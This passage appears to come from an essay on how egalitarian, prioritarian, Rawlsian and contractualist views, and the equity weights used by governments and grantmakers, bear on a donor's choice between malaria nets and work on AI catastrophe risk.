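Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, points out that people have usually tested their views about inequality on populations of the same size, though many health policies change population size. Arrhenius compares a population of two, one person at 10 and one at 20, with a population of 1,000, one person at 10 and 999 at 20.

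| | One at 10, one at 20 | One at 10, 999 at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal pairs | 1 | 999 |
| Equal pairs | 0 | 498,501 |
| Sum of differences | 10 | 9,990 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.17 | 0.0005 |

The larger population is almost perfectly equal by the Gini coefficient, but 999 times as unequal as the smaller one by the sum of differences. Many people would accept the Gini result. The philosopher Shlomi Segall disagrees, because the badly-off person is now worse off than 999 people instead of one.

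As measured by the Gini coefficient, a long future could leave less inequality than extinction would. Suppose 50 people have lived at a wellbeing level of 10 and 50 at 40, which gives a coefficient of 0.3. A short future that adds 100 people at 100 raises it to 0.33, but a long future that adds 10,000 people at 100 lowers it to about 0.007.

Mogensen considers two other ways to resist the second premise. The first is to say that inequality between two people makes one outcome worse than another only if both people exist in both outcomes. Inequalities involving future people would then give us no reason to prevent their births. In 1984, Parfit similarly denied that inequality becomes worse when we add someone whose life is worth living but who is worse off than everyone else. The second is to object that the argument ignores animals, which would go on being unequal after humans died out. But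 human extinction would also prevent new inequalities between humans and animals, which may be the largest of all, so counting animals probably strengthens the egalitarian case for extinction.

### Counting equality as good

The argument also assumes what Arrhenius calls negative egalitarianism, the view that unequal pairs are bad and equal pairs are neutral. Positive egalitarians think equal pairs are good. They can prefer the population of 1,000 without using the Gini coefficient, because it has 498,501 more equal pairs and only 998 more unequal ones. They can also think births are good for equality if enough of the new people are equally well off.

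Positive egalitarianism might have little relevance to real populations if it counted only exact equality of well-being, which is rare. Arrhenius therefore suggests counting rough equality as well. Two people with well-being levels of 9 and 10 might then add some value, two at 8 and 10 might add none, and two at 5 and 10 might make things worse.

Segall raises two objections in *Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* (2019). Positive egalitarians seem committed to seeing something good in creating equally miserable people whose lives are worth not living. They also seem committed to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with equally wonderful lives form about 50 billion billion equal pairs. Twenty billion people with lives barely worth living form about four times as many, so the second population would be better in terms of equality.

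Positive egalitarians can answer that neither the population of wretched lives nor the population of mediocre lives would be better overall, just as pluralists say that levelling down is not better overall. They can also give no value to equality between people whose lives are bad, and cap the total value of equality between people whose lives are barely worth living. These changes avoid the unwelcome results, but they make the value of equality depend on how well off people are, which looks more like a concern for well-being than for equality.

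Mogensen thinks both the additive measure and negative egalitarianism are credible, at least for telic egalitarians, who already think inequality is bad in itself. If so, they should probably accept that extinction would be better in one respect. They already face a similar conclusion in the levelling down objection.

We may also have to choose between two futures with different people in them, one excellent but slightly unequal and the other mediocre and equal. In *Egalitarianism and Repugnant Conclusions*, Petersen argues that the usual levelling down objection fails here because the people in the mediocre future are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, and are better off if existing can benefit people. Petersen replaces it with the impersonal objection that it is hard to believe the mediocre future is better in any way when everyone in the other would have a much better life.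 This matters for AI work aimed at the quality of the future because it may change who exists.

### How heavily inequality can weigh

Pluralists can still think extinction would be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive and prevent every good life that might have followed. They can hold that these losses far outweigh any gain in equality, but whether their formula implies this depends on how the penalty for inequality grows.

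Suppose half the population has a well-being of 50 and half has 150, and we subtract *a* times the sum of the differences between every pair of people from total well-being. With *n* people, the total is 100*n* and the penalty is *a* × 25*n*². The penalty grows with the square of the population, so it exceeds the total once *n* is greater than 4/*a*. Even if *a* is only one in a billion, that happens at four billion people. A world with today's population and this much inequality would then count as worse than an empty one.

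Pluralists can avoid this by making the penalty proportional to the population. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) describes a view that multiplies the average difference between people by the number of people and a weight α, then subtracts the result from total well-being. The weight α must be below one half, because otherwise raising someone's well-being could make the world worse. In the example, the average difference is 50, so at α = 0.25 the penalty is 12.5 per person and the world's value is 87.5% of its total well-being, whatever the size of the population.

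The penalty can still count against some births, such as those of people who would be much worse off than everyone else. But this kind of egalitarian can value a future with many good lives almost as much as a utilitarian does.

Mogensen suggests that justice works in the same way as equality, in that there will be more injustices if people continue to be born, so preventing injustice might be easiest if nobody else existed. But justice may be harder to outweigh, because egalitarians readily agree that well-being can outweigh equality, whereas some political philosophers give justice priority over almost everything else. Anyone who does that and also ranks outcomes by how little injustice they contain would struggle to explain what is bad about a world without people. Almost nobody has worked out how to add up justice and injustice across a whole world, so it's unclear whether this argument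 succeeds.

### Deaths of people now alive

Mogensen's argument is about a world in which births stop. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone suddenly would also end people's lives at very different ages. If three people aged 5, 40 and 75 would each have lived to 80, and each year of life counts as one unit of well-being, they would all have ended up with 80 units. If they die today, they end up with 5, 40 and 75, so sudden extinction creates inequality among them that would not otherwise have existed.

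The real population is already unequal, so the effect can be in either direction. The next table uses the two-year-old and the two adults from the earlier examples.

| | Two-year-old | Poor adult | Rich adult | Sum of differences | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All live on | 25 | 25 | 70 | 90 | 0.25 |
| All die now | 1 | 15 | 40 | 78 | 0.46 |

The sum of differences falls slightly because the rich adult loses the most. But the Gini coefficient nearly doubles, because the child is left with almost nothing while average well-being falls by more than half. So an egalitarian who uses the Gini coefficient has no reason to think everyone dying together would make these people more equal.

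A catastrophe might also spare some people. Ayala-López (2016), in *Extinction or unfair survival of a few?*, revises Parfit's case of a disaster that kills 99% of humanity so that the surviving 1% are people whose social power gave them early warning and a safe place to go. Ayala-López hypothesizes that this outcome is at least as likely as extinction and concludes that preventing it should be as high a priority.

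The claim about likelihood is weak because it rests on a lack of evidence against it. In the online discussion, one reader pointed out that a nuclear war might spare remote tribes in the Amazon and kill bankers in Manhattan. Another noted that preventing extinction might be the best way to avoid a future in which only a privileged few survive, in which case the two aims wouldn't compete for money. A third argued that most of the value of survival lies in later generations, so it matters less who the first survivors are.

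We can see what equality adds by taking just the two adults and changing who survives.

| Who survives | Poor adult | Rich adult | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 70 | 45 | 95 |
| Only the rich adult | 15 | 70 | 55 | 85 |
| Only the poor adult | 25 | 40 | 15 | 65 |
| Neither | 15 | 40 | 25 | 55 |

In terms of equality alone, the worst result is that only the rich adult survives, and the death of both is better than the survival of both. A pluralist who subtracts a times the difference from the total ranks the rich adult surviving alone above the death of both whenever a is below 1. Levelling down the rich adult makes things worse overall for the same values of a. So in this case, a pluralist who thinks levelling down is never an overall improvement must also prefer the rich adult surviving alone to extinction. The comparison leaves out later generations, who might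 inherit the inequality if AI helped the survivors' heirs keep power.

### When most lives are unaffected

Total utilitarianism and total prioritarianism are additive, which means that the value of a world is the sum of the separate values of the lives in it. If future lives are good, twice as many are worth twice as much. Average and egalitarian views are not additive, so they may put much less weight on the size of the future. Tarsney and Thomas show that this difference can shrink or disappear when a large "background population" exists regardless of what we choose.

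They begin with ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1. We could either raise them all to 2 or create some number of new people at 1.5. Someone who cares only about average well-being prefers to help the existing people, however many new people there would be, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2. If we also count ten trillion past lives at 0, both options barely move the average, and creating new people becomes better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. In general, as the background population grows, average views come to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average well-being.

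Many egalitarian views come to agree with a form of prioritarianism in the same way. Under the rule that subtracts α times the average difference for each person, a life at level w contributes approximately:

f(w) = w − 2α × (average distance between w and the background levels) + α × (average difference within the background)

Suppose half the background population has a well-being of 10, half has a well-being of 50, and α is 0.25. A unit of well-being then counts as 1.5 for someone below 10, 1 for someone between 10 and 50, and 0.5 for someone above 50. A new life makes the world better if its well-being is above about 6.7. If the background population is large enough, ten times as many new people at a given level contribute about ten times as much value.

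Tarsney and Thomas's results for these views apply only if the penalty for inequality grows in proportion to the population or doesn't grow with it at all. The plain sum of differences grows faster, so the results don't support an egalitarian who uses it to argue against births. Another exception is a view that multiplies each person's well-being by a weight that shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step up from the worst-off. With a large background population, this view gives the worse-off such extreme priority that adding one excellent life can make things worse than any number of even better lives could make up for, a result Tarsney and Thomas call crazy.

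For most of the views they cover, the question is whether the real background population is large enough. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, more than ten times as many as are alive now. If all mammals count, and 100 billion have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, living ten years on average, the total is about 660 million billion. Weighting them by brain cells and lifespan cuts this to about 23 trillion. There may be far more lives on other planets, but that is speculation.

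One could object that we should ignore lives our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that if they did this, two people who hold the same average view but act at different times could work against each other and produce an outcome both consider worse than another they could have had. They also note that for someone deciding whether to spend $1 million on bed nets or on long-term risks, most people alive now and in the near future count as background too, because the nets affect so few of them.

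Tarsney and Thomas don't claim to have proved that the background population is large enough. The 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals outnumber the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, but not the 10²⁴ in their main one. A background population too small to make an average view fully additive can still make that view give much more weight to preventing extinction.

Egalitarians who rely on animals for a large background population lose the extra weight for the poor if most of those animals had lifetime well-being close to zero, which Tarsney and Thomas consider plausible. Nearly every human with a life worth living is then above nearly all of the animals, so under the formula above, a unit of well-being counts the same for a poor person as for a rich one, namely 1 − 2α. Such an egalitarian would rank bed nets and AI safety almost as a total utilitarian does. Leaving animals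 out restores the extra weight, and Mogensen finds it very hard to believe that inequality between humans and animals matters. But the known background is then only about 100 billion past humans plus the people today's choices don't affect, which may be too few for egalitarians to value a very large future as additive views do.

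## Maximin and Rawls's theory of justice

Prioritarians, and egalitarians who also care about total well-being, think that a large enough gain to many people can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off. Under maximin no gain is large enough, because only the worst position counts. Two different rules share this name. Maximin over people selects the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. Maximin over results selects the option whose worst possible result is best. If V(a, s) is the value of option a when the world turns out to be in state s, the rules are:

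Over people: choose the outcome x with the highest minimum of w₁(x), w₂(x), …, w_N(x)

Over results: choose the option a with the highest minimum of V(a, s) across all possible states s

Maximin over people is a view about fairness that applies even when nothing is uncertain, whereas maximin over results is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Even a utilitarian could adopt the latter, using total well-being as V.

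### Nets and AI work under each rule

Maximin over people may not favour nets, even though malaria's victims are among the worst-off people alive. Some baby will die within minutes of birth whatever a donor funds. If that baby has the lowest lifetime well-being in every outcome, the rule ranks nets and AI work equally.

Comparing people's prospects instead of their completed lives breaks the tie, but the choice then depends on a single person. Nets are better if the child with the worst prospects lives where malaria is common and would get a net. If that child has an incurable illness and lives where there is no malaria, nets do nothing for them, but AI work might slightly lower their chance of dying even sooner in a catastrophe. AI work would then be better, no matter how many lives the nets would have saved.

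Applying maximin to outcomes seems to favour work on AI risk, since extinction is the worst that could happen. The table shows what a million dollars would do in three possible states of the world.

| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe unless the donor funds AI work | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | Everyone dies, but 200 children live longer first | Everyone dies, but 200 children live longer first | 200 children survive |
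| AI work | Everyone dies | Everyone survives except the 200 children | The 200 children die |

The worst result of AI work is that everyone dies anyway. Nets have a slightly better worst result, because some children live a few more years before the end. Maximin therefore favours nets, but for a reason unrelated to the children's poverty. If AI work were sure to prevent any catastrophe, its worst result would no longer be that everyone dies, and maximin would favour it however unlikely the catastrophe was. But no donation can remove the risk entirely, and because maximin ignores probabilities, it does not count reducing the risk as a benefit.

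### The difference principle

The philosopher John Rawls made concern for the worst-off central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Under his difference principle, economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged group as much as possible. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take precedence over this principle. Because Rawls compares the expectations of social groups, a single baby's death does not determine what the principle requires.

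Picchio (2024) argues in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that Rawls's difference principle is less demanding than maximin over people. Suppose three economic policies would give the least and most advantaged groups incomes of (3, 3), (4, 6) and (5, 12). Maximin selects the last policy. On Picchio's reading, citizens who would rather work less may stay at (4, 6), because the inequality there still helps the least advantaged. Rawls bases the principle mainly on reciprocity, the idea that people who do better should do so on terms that benefit others too.

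The difference principle also applies only within a society. Rawls treats international justice separately, so a donor in a rich country can't simply cite the principle as a reason to buy bed nets for people abroad. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have argued for extending it to the whole world, which Rawls declined to do.

Contractualists compare individuals' claims wherever those individuals live. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if the agent can't justify it to others, and people can't combine many small complaints into one large one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that a contractualist donor should generally prefer malaria nets to work on extinction risk. It measures people's claims by how much the donor's choice would improve their prospects. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each,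 Amy has by far the strongest claim, so a donor who can't help everyone should probably help her. Similarly, if a net removes a 2% chance of death, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 gives each living person a claim only 1/200 as strong. Future people have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them will almost certainly never exist. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work is better if the risk to people now alive and the difference the donor can make are both large enough, but it doubts that most people's estimates are that high. This view can also favour the option that prevents fewer deaths. Helping Amy prevents half a death in expectation, while helping the others would prevent two.

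### The veil of ignorance

Rawls defends principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own talents, wealth and place in society. They want to do well for themselves, but can't favour themselves because they don't know who they are. Rawls thinks it is reasonable for them to use maximin over results when three conditions hold:

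1. They can't estimate the probabilities.
2. They have little to gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have results that they could hardly accept.

Picchio notes that Rawls later tied maximin reasoning mainly to the basic liberties and said that *A Theory of Justice* had encouraged a mistaken link with the difference principle.

The economist John Harsanyi objected that maximin makes people absurdly cautious. Someone in New York choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected well-being, and so choose the society with the highest average well-being. In Nagel's case of the two children, maximin favours the city, whereas Harsanyi's rule favours the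 suburb.

Rawls and Harsanyi may disagree less than it seems. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, point out that Rawls treats maximin as a rule of thumb for special conditions. If people care very little about gains above a guaranteed minimum and could hardly bear to fall below it, Harsanyi's calculation will probably lead to the same choice as maximin.

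A donor's choice between bed nets and AI work doesn't meet all of Rawls's conditions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely that the donor may have no reliable probabilities, and people could hardly accept extinction. But neither option guarantees a tolerable minimum, because everyone might die either way. Maximin fits better when a government could ban a dangerous AI project and be confident that the ban would work. Even then, the second condition fails if the project could bring very large benefits, such as the much longer lives that Bostrom describes.

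### Saving for later generations

Rawls limits the difference principle with a principle of just savings. If one generation consumed everything, its poorest members might gain, but later generations would suffer. Each generation must therefore save, at a lower rate while people are poor and a higher rate as they grow richer, until society can support just institutions. After that, later generations need only maintain those institutions and the wealth they depend on.

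Maximin over results can't justify this saving, as Picchio's figures for each generation's income show:

| | First generation | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who doesn't know which generation they will belong to, and who wants the best worst case, will choose not to save, to avoid ending up with 1. Rawls faced a related problem, though he did not use maximin here. The people behind the veil all belong to one generation, but they don't know which. Nothing they do can change how much their ancestors saved, so if they care only about themselves, they will save nothing.

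Rawls first answered that the choosers represent families and care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected that this assumes the duty to save instead of deriving it. She noted that in a theory of perfect justice, the choosers can assume that other generations follow the same principle. Rawls adopted a similar view, on which people must choose the savings rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Picchio worries that the first generation has no earlier savers to benefit from, but thinks the choosers should take the chance because the possible gains are large and the worst result is still bearable.

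In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen explains English's repair with evidential decision theory. Under this theory, people choose the option they would be happiest to learn they will choose, even if choosing it only indicates a good result without causing it. If every generation follows the same principle, choosing to save is good news because it indicates that one's ancestors saved too. The choosers must weigh this news against the cost of their own saving.

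How much the choosers would save depends on how they handle uncertainty. Mogensen contrasts Rawls's hope for a modest requirement with a utilitarian model by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which the present generation must save at least two-thirds of its output. Mogensen does not settle which is closer to the truth. If the choosers could pick the savings rate they would most like their ancestors to have followed, they might choose a very high one.

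Gustafsson and Mogensen later argue that the choosers would maximize expected average well-being, which gives no special weight to the worst-off. In one of their examples, each person in the first generation has a well-being of 5 if that generation doesn't save and 1 if it does. Saving creates a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist, with 13 each. The average is 7 if the second generation exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected average is 4 and the choosers would not save. They would save only if the second generation's chance of existing were above two-thirds. A high risk of extinction therefore weakens the case for ordinary saving. But it gives people who do save a reason to reduce the risk, since each percentage point added to the chance of survival raises the expected average by 0.06.

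### Just institutions and human survival

In Rawls's theory, the duty to preserve just institutions takes priority over the difference principle. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy those institutions. If the duty covers such a catastrophe, a government should reduce the risk of one before raising the incomes of its poorest citizens.

However, a duty to leave later generations just institutions may not include a duty to ensure that later generations exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen imagine a first generation that can either save for a much richer second generation or consume everything and leave no descendants. If the people behind the veil think their choice determines who will exist, they can infer that they belong to the first generation, because only that generation exists under both options. They would then choose to consume everything and let humanity end. This choice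 passes the test of wanting earlier generations to have followed the same principle, since there were none.

Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this result by treating the choice as evidence of which principle society follows, not as the cause of society following it. The choosers can then no longer infer that they are in the first generation. Because they might belong to the richer generation, they have a self-interested reason to prefer a principle under which humanity continues, but only if later lives would be good enough.

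The duty covers permanent dictatorship more clearly than extinction. If someone used AI to seize power forever, later generations would exist and would live under unjust institutions. A follower of Rawls therefore has a stronger reason to fund work against such a takeover than to fund work that only prevents extinction.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers of climate justice rarely discuss extinction. They usually begin with ideal theory, which assumes that everyone does what justice requires. A just limit on warming would rule out harms much smaller than extinction, such as setting back the fight against poverty, so extinction never comes up. The same reasoning would apply to a just limit on the risks that AI developers may impose. Extinction becomes relevant in non-ideal theory, which deals with people who fail to do what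 justice requires.

McLaughlin considers three ways to bring extinction into non-ideal theory. One draws on Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable in itself, so each generation has some reason to sustain it. McLaughlin thinks this reason may add little to the duty to prevent suffering, and worries that talk of humanity as a whole hides injustices between groups. Another uses Samuel Scheffler's argument that people need to expect a human future to find their own lives meaningful. Surveys of young people only partly support this, since many who fear that climate change has doomed humanity are distressed but have not given up.

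McLaughlin finds the remaining approach the most promising. On this approach, the possibility of catastrophe may help justify protest that goes beyond ordinary civil disobedience, such as damaging property that causes high emissions. This is about how people may resist injustice, and does not show that a donor should fund AI work before bed nets. Frick's and Scheffler's arguments are more relevant to that choice, but neither shows that preventing extinction takes priority over helping the poorest.

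### Whether maximin favours extinction

If maximin over people covers everyone who will ever live, it may even favour extinction. Suppose the worst life so far had a well-being of −50, and a long future would contain billions of people at 100 and one at −60. Extinction would keep the minimum at −50, so it would be the better outcome under maximin, regardless of the billions of good lives. A larger future population makes it more likely that someone will be worse off than anyone before.

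Several replies are possible, but each makes the value of humanity's future depend on a guess about the single worst life. Some past person may already have had a life as bad as any future life will be, in which case survival would not lower the minimum. The catastrophe might itself cause the worst life of all, if someone died slowly and in great pain. Human survival might also prevent worse suffering among animals or whatever intelligent species came after us.

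Rawls has a better answer, because the difference principle governs a society's institutions and doesn't rank all possible histories. If it applied to every act, having a child who turned out to be badly off could be unjust even under fair institutions. Someone who uses maximin to rank whole histories can't give this answer, and has to either accept that one miserable life could outweigh any number of good ones or give up the rule.

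Giving bad results extra weight can count against preventing extinction even if we don't look only at the worst one. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) presents a model in which a long happy future has a one in 100,000 chance and an equally long miserable future has a one in ten million chance. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good but a hundred times less likely, so preventing extinction has a high expected value. Pettigrew then applies Buchak's theory of caution, with a degree of caution at which someone would take a sure gain of 36 over an even chance of 100 or nothing. The miserable future now gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so a cautious donor should prefer to do nothing, and should prefer even more to fund a painless end to humanity. At this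 degree of caution, the ranking reverses if the happy future is more than about two and a half times as good as the miserable one is bad. It can also reverse if the donor's money raises the chance of a happy future relative to a miserable one, as some AI safety work aims to do. Pettigrew expects many people to see the conclusion as a reason to reject longtermist assumptions about value, but takes no position on this.

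## Equity weights in cost-effectiveness models

Donors and governments that want to favour poor people rarely use maximin or choose a priority parameter. Adler and Norheim acknowledge that prioritarianism has not yet influenced government practice the way other economic ideas have. Some institutions instead multiply gains by equity weights, which make a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. These weights can make cash transfers look many times more cost-effective. They change the comparison between bed nets and work on AI risk much less, because both mainly prevent deaths, and a model can count every death equally regardless of the victim's income.

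### Money, well-being and risk

People who build these models often run together three claims:

- An extra dollar does less good for a richer person, at a rate set by the income elasticity (η).
- An extra unit of well-being matters less when it goes to someone better off, at a rate set by the priority parameter (γ).
- A sure result is better than a gamble with the same average result.

The claim about well-being is a moral one. How much good a dollar does is mostly a question of fact once we have settled what makes a life go well, and a utilitarian can accept any answer. Risk aversion is a psychological fact when it describes how people gamble with their own money, but it becomes a claim about how one ought to choose when a donor applies it to other people's lives.

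Economists add to the confusion by estimating η from the risks people take, a method Adler and Treich describe in climate economics. On this method, someone who is indifferent between keeping their income and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it has η = 1, and someone who refuses the gamble has a higher η. But people may refuse partly because they dislike risk itself, and then the method overstates how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises.

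A high η can also have the same effect as giving priority to the worse-off. Suppose average income is $12,000 a year, one person has $1,200, and well-being rises with the logarithm of income from zero at $500. If everyone lives equally long on a steady income, an extra dollar does ten times as much good for the poor person as for the average person. The average person also has 3.6 times as much well-being, so a prioritarian with γ = 1 gives the poor person's dollar a weight of 36. A utilitarian who thought that η was 1.56 would use the same weight, so readers can't tell from the weight alone which view it reflects.

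Coefficient Giving's method leaves out aversion to risk. According to its *Cost-Effectiveness*, a near-certain return of 3,000 times the money spent and a 10% chance of 30,000 times would both pass its test. A donor who valued returns by their square root would value the near-certain return about three times as much, and would probably avoid funding AI safety. But a donor who applied the same caution to how the whole world fares would have more reason to prevent catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill argued.

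### How governments weight income

The usual equity weight compares a person's income with the average:

equity weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

| Own income, relative to average | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the average | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Half | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| One tenth | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| One hundredth | 100 | 398 | 1,000 |

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, sets η at 1.3 and uses median income instead of the average. Officials who apply the weights must also show the unweighted results. For discounting, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 but sets η at 1.0. The Treasury therefore assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls faster with income when comparing rich and poor people today than when comparing people today with richer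 people in the future. If incomes grow by 2% a year, using 1.3 for both would raise the discount rate by 0.6 percentage points.

Circular A-4, the US guidance on analysing regulations, first allowed income weights in 2023. The White House office responsible defended the change partly by saying that Britain had used them for two decades. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) found weights in only five of 907 British, American and EU analyses from 2016 to 2020. All five were among the 489 British analyses and mainly concerned transfers of income between rich and poor. The sample generally leaves out public spending programmes, so it may miss some British use of weights. The Trump administration has since ordered a return to the 2003 version of the circular, which encourages agencies to analyse who gains and loses but doesn't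 mention weights.

### How grantmakers compare income with lives

GiveWell (2025) measures income gains in doublings. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a value of 1 whatever the person started with, which amounts to setting η at 1. Preventing the death of a newborn is worth 84, of a five-year-old 134, of a forty-year-old 86, and of someone over 80 12. These values don't depend on income.

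The economists Ligon and Woolley (2022) argue in *GiveWell’s Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor* that GiveWell's use of doublings makes the value of money fall too slowly as people get richer. If η were 1.5, doubling the consumption of someone on $250 a year would do 1.4 times as much good as doubling that of someone on $500, but GiveWell's method counts the two as equal.

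In early 2019, GiveWell's staff assigned a value of 48 to a child's death and 85 to an adult's. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued young children's lives much more highly than adults'. It changed both values to 100, and later adjusted them by age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. A child's death used to count 0.56 times as much as an adult's, and a five-year-old's now counts 1.56 times as much as a forty-year-old's. This change raises the estimated value of bed nets relative to AI work, since nets mostly save children.

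GiveWell calls its current approach unsatisfactory. IDinsight, which ran the survey, describes problems with it in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. Many respondents chose to save another life no matter how many cash transfers they would have to give up, and what people say about such hypothetical choices may differ from what they would do. GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025.

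Coefficient Giving also uses η = 1. Its unit is the good that one dollar does for someone on $50,000 a year, so a dollar to someone on $500 counts as 100. That multiplier holds only for small gifts, because a large gift makes the recipient richer. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, gives the exact formula:

value = $50,000 × ln((income gain + starting income) ÷ starting income)

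Coefficient Giving values a healthy year of life at about $100,000, roughly the value of doubling someone's income for three years. Giving $500 to someone living on $500 a year doubles their income for one year, so it is worth about $35,000, or $69 for each dollar given. Coefficient Giving usually requires about $2,000 of value for each dollar spent, equivalent to buying a healthy year of life for $50.

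### The value of a statistical life

Governments usually put a price on preventing deaths by using the value of a statistical life, which is calculated from what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley report that this was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Researchers get such figures by asking people directly, or by looking at what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work.

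Poor people can pay less for safety even if they value their lives just as much. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reviewed estimates of how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income. A commission chaired by Lisa Robinson and funded by the Gates Foundation had recommended starting from a US value of 160 times income and trying income elasticities of 1.0 and 1.5. For someone on $50,000, that gives $8 million. For someone on $500, an elasticity of 1.0 gives $80,000. An elasticity of 1.5 gives $8,000, which the commission's floor of 20 times income raises to $10,000. A model that added up these values without weights would count the life of an American on $50,000 as much as the lives of 100 people on $500, or 800 with the higher elasticity and the floor.

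Equity weights can correct this. If the value of a life is k times the person's own income, and η = 1, the weighted value is:

k × own income × (average income ÷ own income) = k × average income

The person's own income cancels out, so every life counts the same, but this is exact only when η equals the elasticity of the value of a statistical life. The next table shows how much the life of someone on $500 counts relative to the life of someone on $50,000, without the commission's floor.

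| Elasticity of the value of a statistical life | No weights | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A model that already gives every life the same dollar value doesn't need the correction that equity weights provide. Applying them anyway, with η = 1, would make the poor person's life count 100 times as much as the rich person's. The fact that a dollar does more good for the poor doesn't justify this, because they stand to lose their lives rather than money, though someone might defend extra priority for them on other grounds.

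Willingness to pay may also be a poor guide to what an extra year is worth at very low incomes. Studies in rich countries find that people value a year of life at 2.5 to 4 years of income. If the right figure is 4 for someone on $50,000, and the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of income, then a year lived on about $916 would be worth nothing to the person living it, much as in Adler's study of Americans. But the people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana had about $300 a year each, and their answers implied that an extra year was worth 2.1 to 3.8 years of their income. Even allowing for the survey's problems, this is evidence that the zero point is lower.

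### Aid and catastrophe in one model

Coefficient Giving doesn't use its dollar units to compare bed nets with AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that the framework behind these units covered only human health and income, and that it divided its money among several worldviews instead of measuring everything in one unit. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, also treats the framework as separate from the funder's work on global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities has built a cross-cause model that does make such comparisons.

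The next table makes a simple comparison of this kind in Coefficient Giving's units. It assumes that nets and AI work each prevent one death for $5,000, that nets save only young children and that AI work saves only adults. Following Open Philanthropy's 2021 figures for malaria, a young child's death counts as 51 healthy years lost and an adult's as 32. A healthy year is worth $100,000 whoever lives it.

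| Value of one dollar spent on | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for someone on $500 | 100 | 398 | 1,000 |
| Nets | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| AI work | 640 | 640 | 640 |

When η rises from 1 to 1.5, cash transfers go from less than a sixth as valuable as AI work to more than one and a half times as valuable. Bed nets are 1.6 times as valuable as AI work across that range, entirely because of the ages of the people saved.

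A modeller could instead base the value of a healthy year on what very poor people would give up for it, as GiveWell's survey tried to do. Raising η would then increase the value of a poor person's income and the value of a healthy year in the same proportion, so cash would not become more cost-effective relative to nets. If the model gave everyone's healthy years that higher value, AI work would gain as much as nets, and the ranking of the two would not change. It could change only if the model gave different deaths different weights, and the effect of those weights is limited in the ways worked out earlier.

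Income weights matter more for a disaster that destroys wealth. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. With η = 1, a dollar lost by someone with an income of $50,000 counts a hundredth as much as a dollar lost by someone with an income of $500, so a global model would give less weight to financial losses in rich countries, but not to deaths there. The value of η also matters when a model weighs faster growth against a risk of extinction, as the economist Charles Jones's models of AI do.

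The same distinction affects discounting. HM Treasury discounts most benefits at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years but discounts health and life at 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. After 30 years, a financial benefit keeps about 36% of its value, compared with about 64% for a life saved. Using the higher rate for everything would undervalue work against a catastrophe that might be decades away.

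HM Treasury also includes a 1% allowance for catastrophic risk in its discount rate. Adler and Treich object to a similar allowance in the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, because it treats the risk of extinction as fixed when climate change may raise it. A government that used a fixed allowance to judge AI safety work would make the same mistake, since the purpose of that work is to lower the risk.

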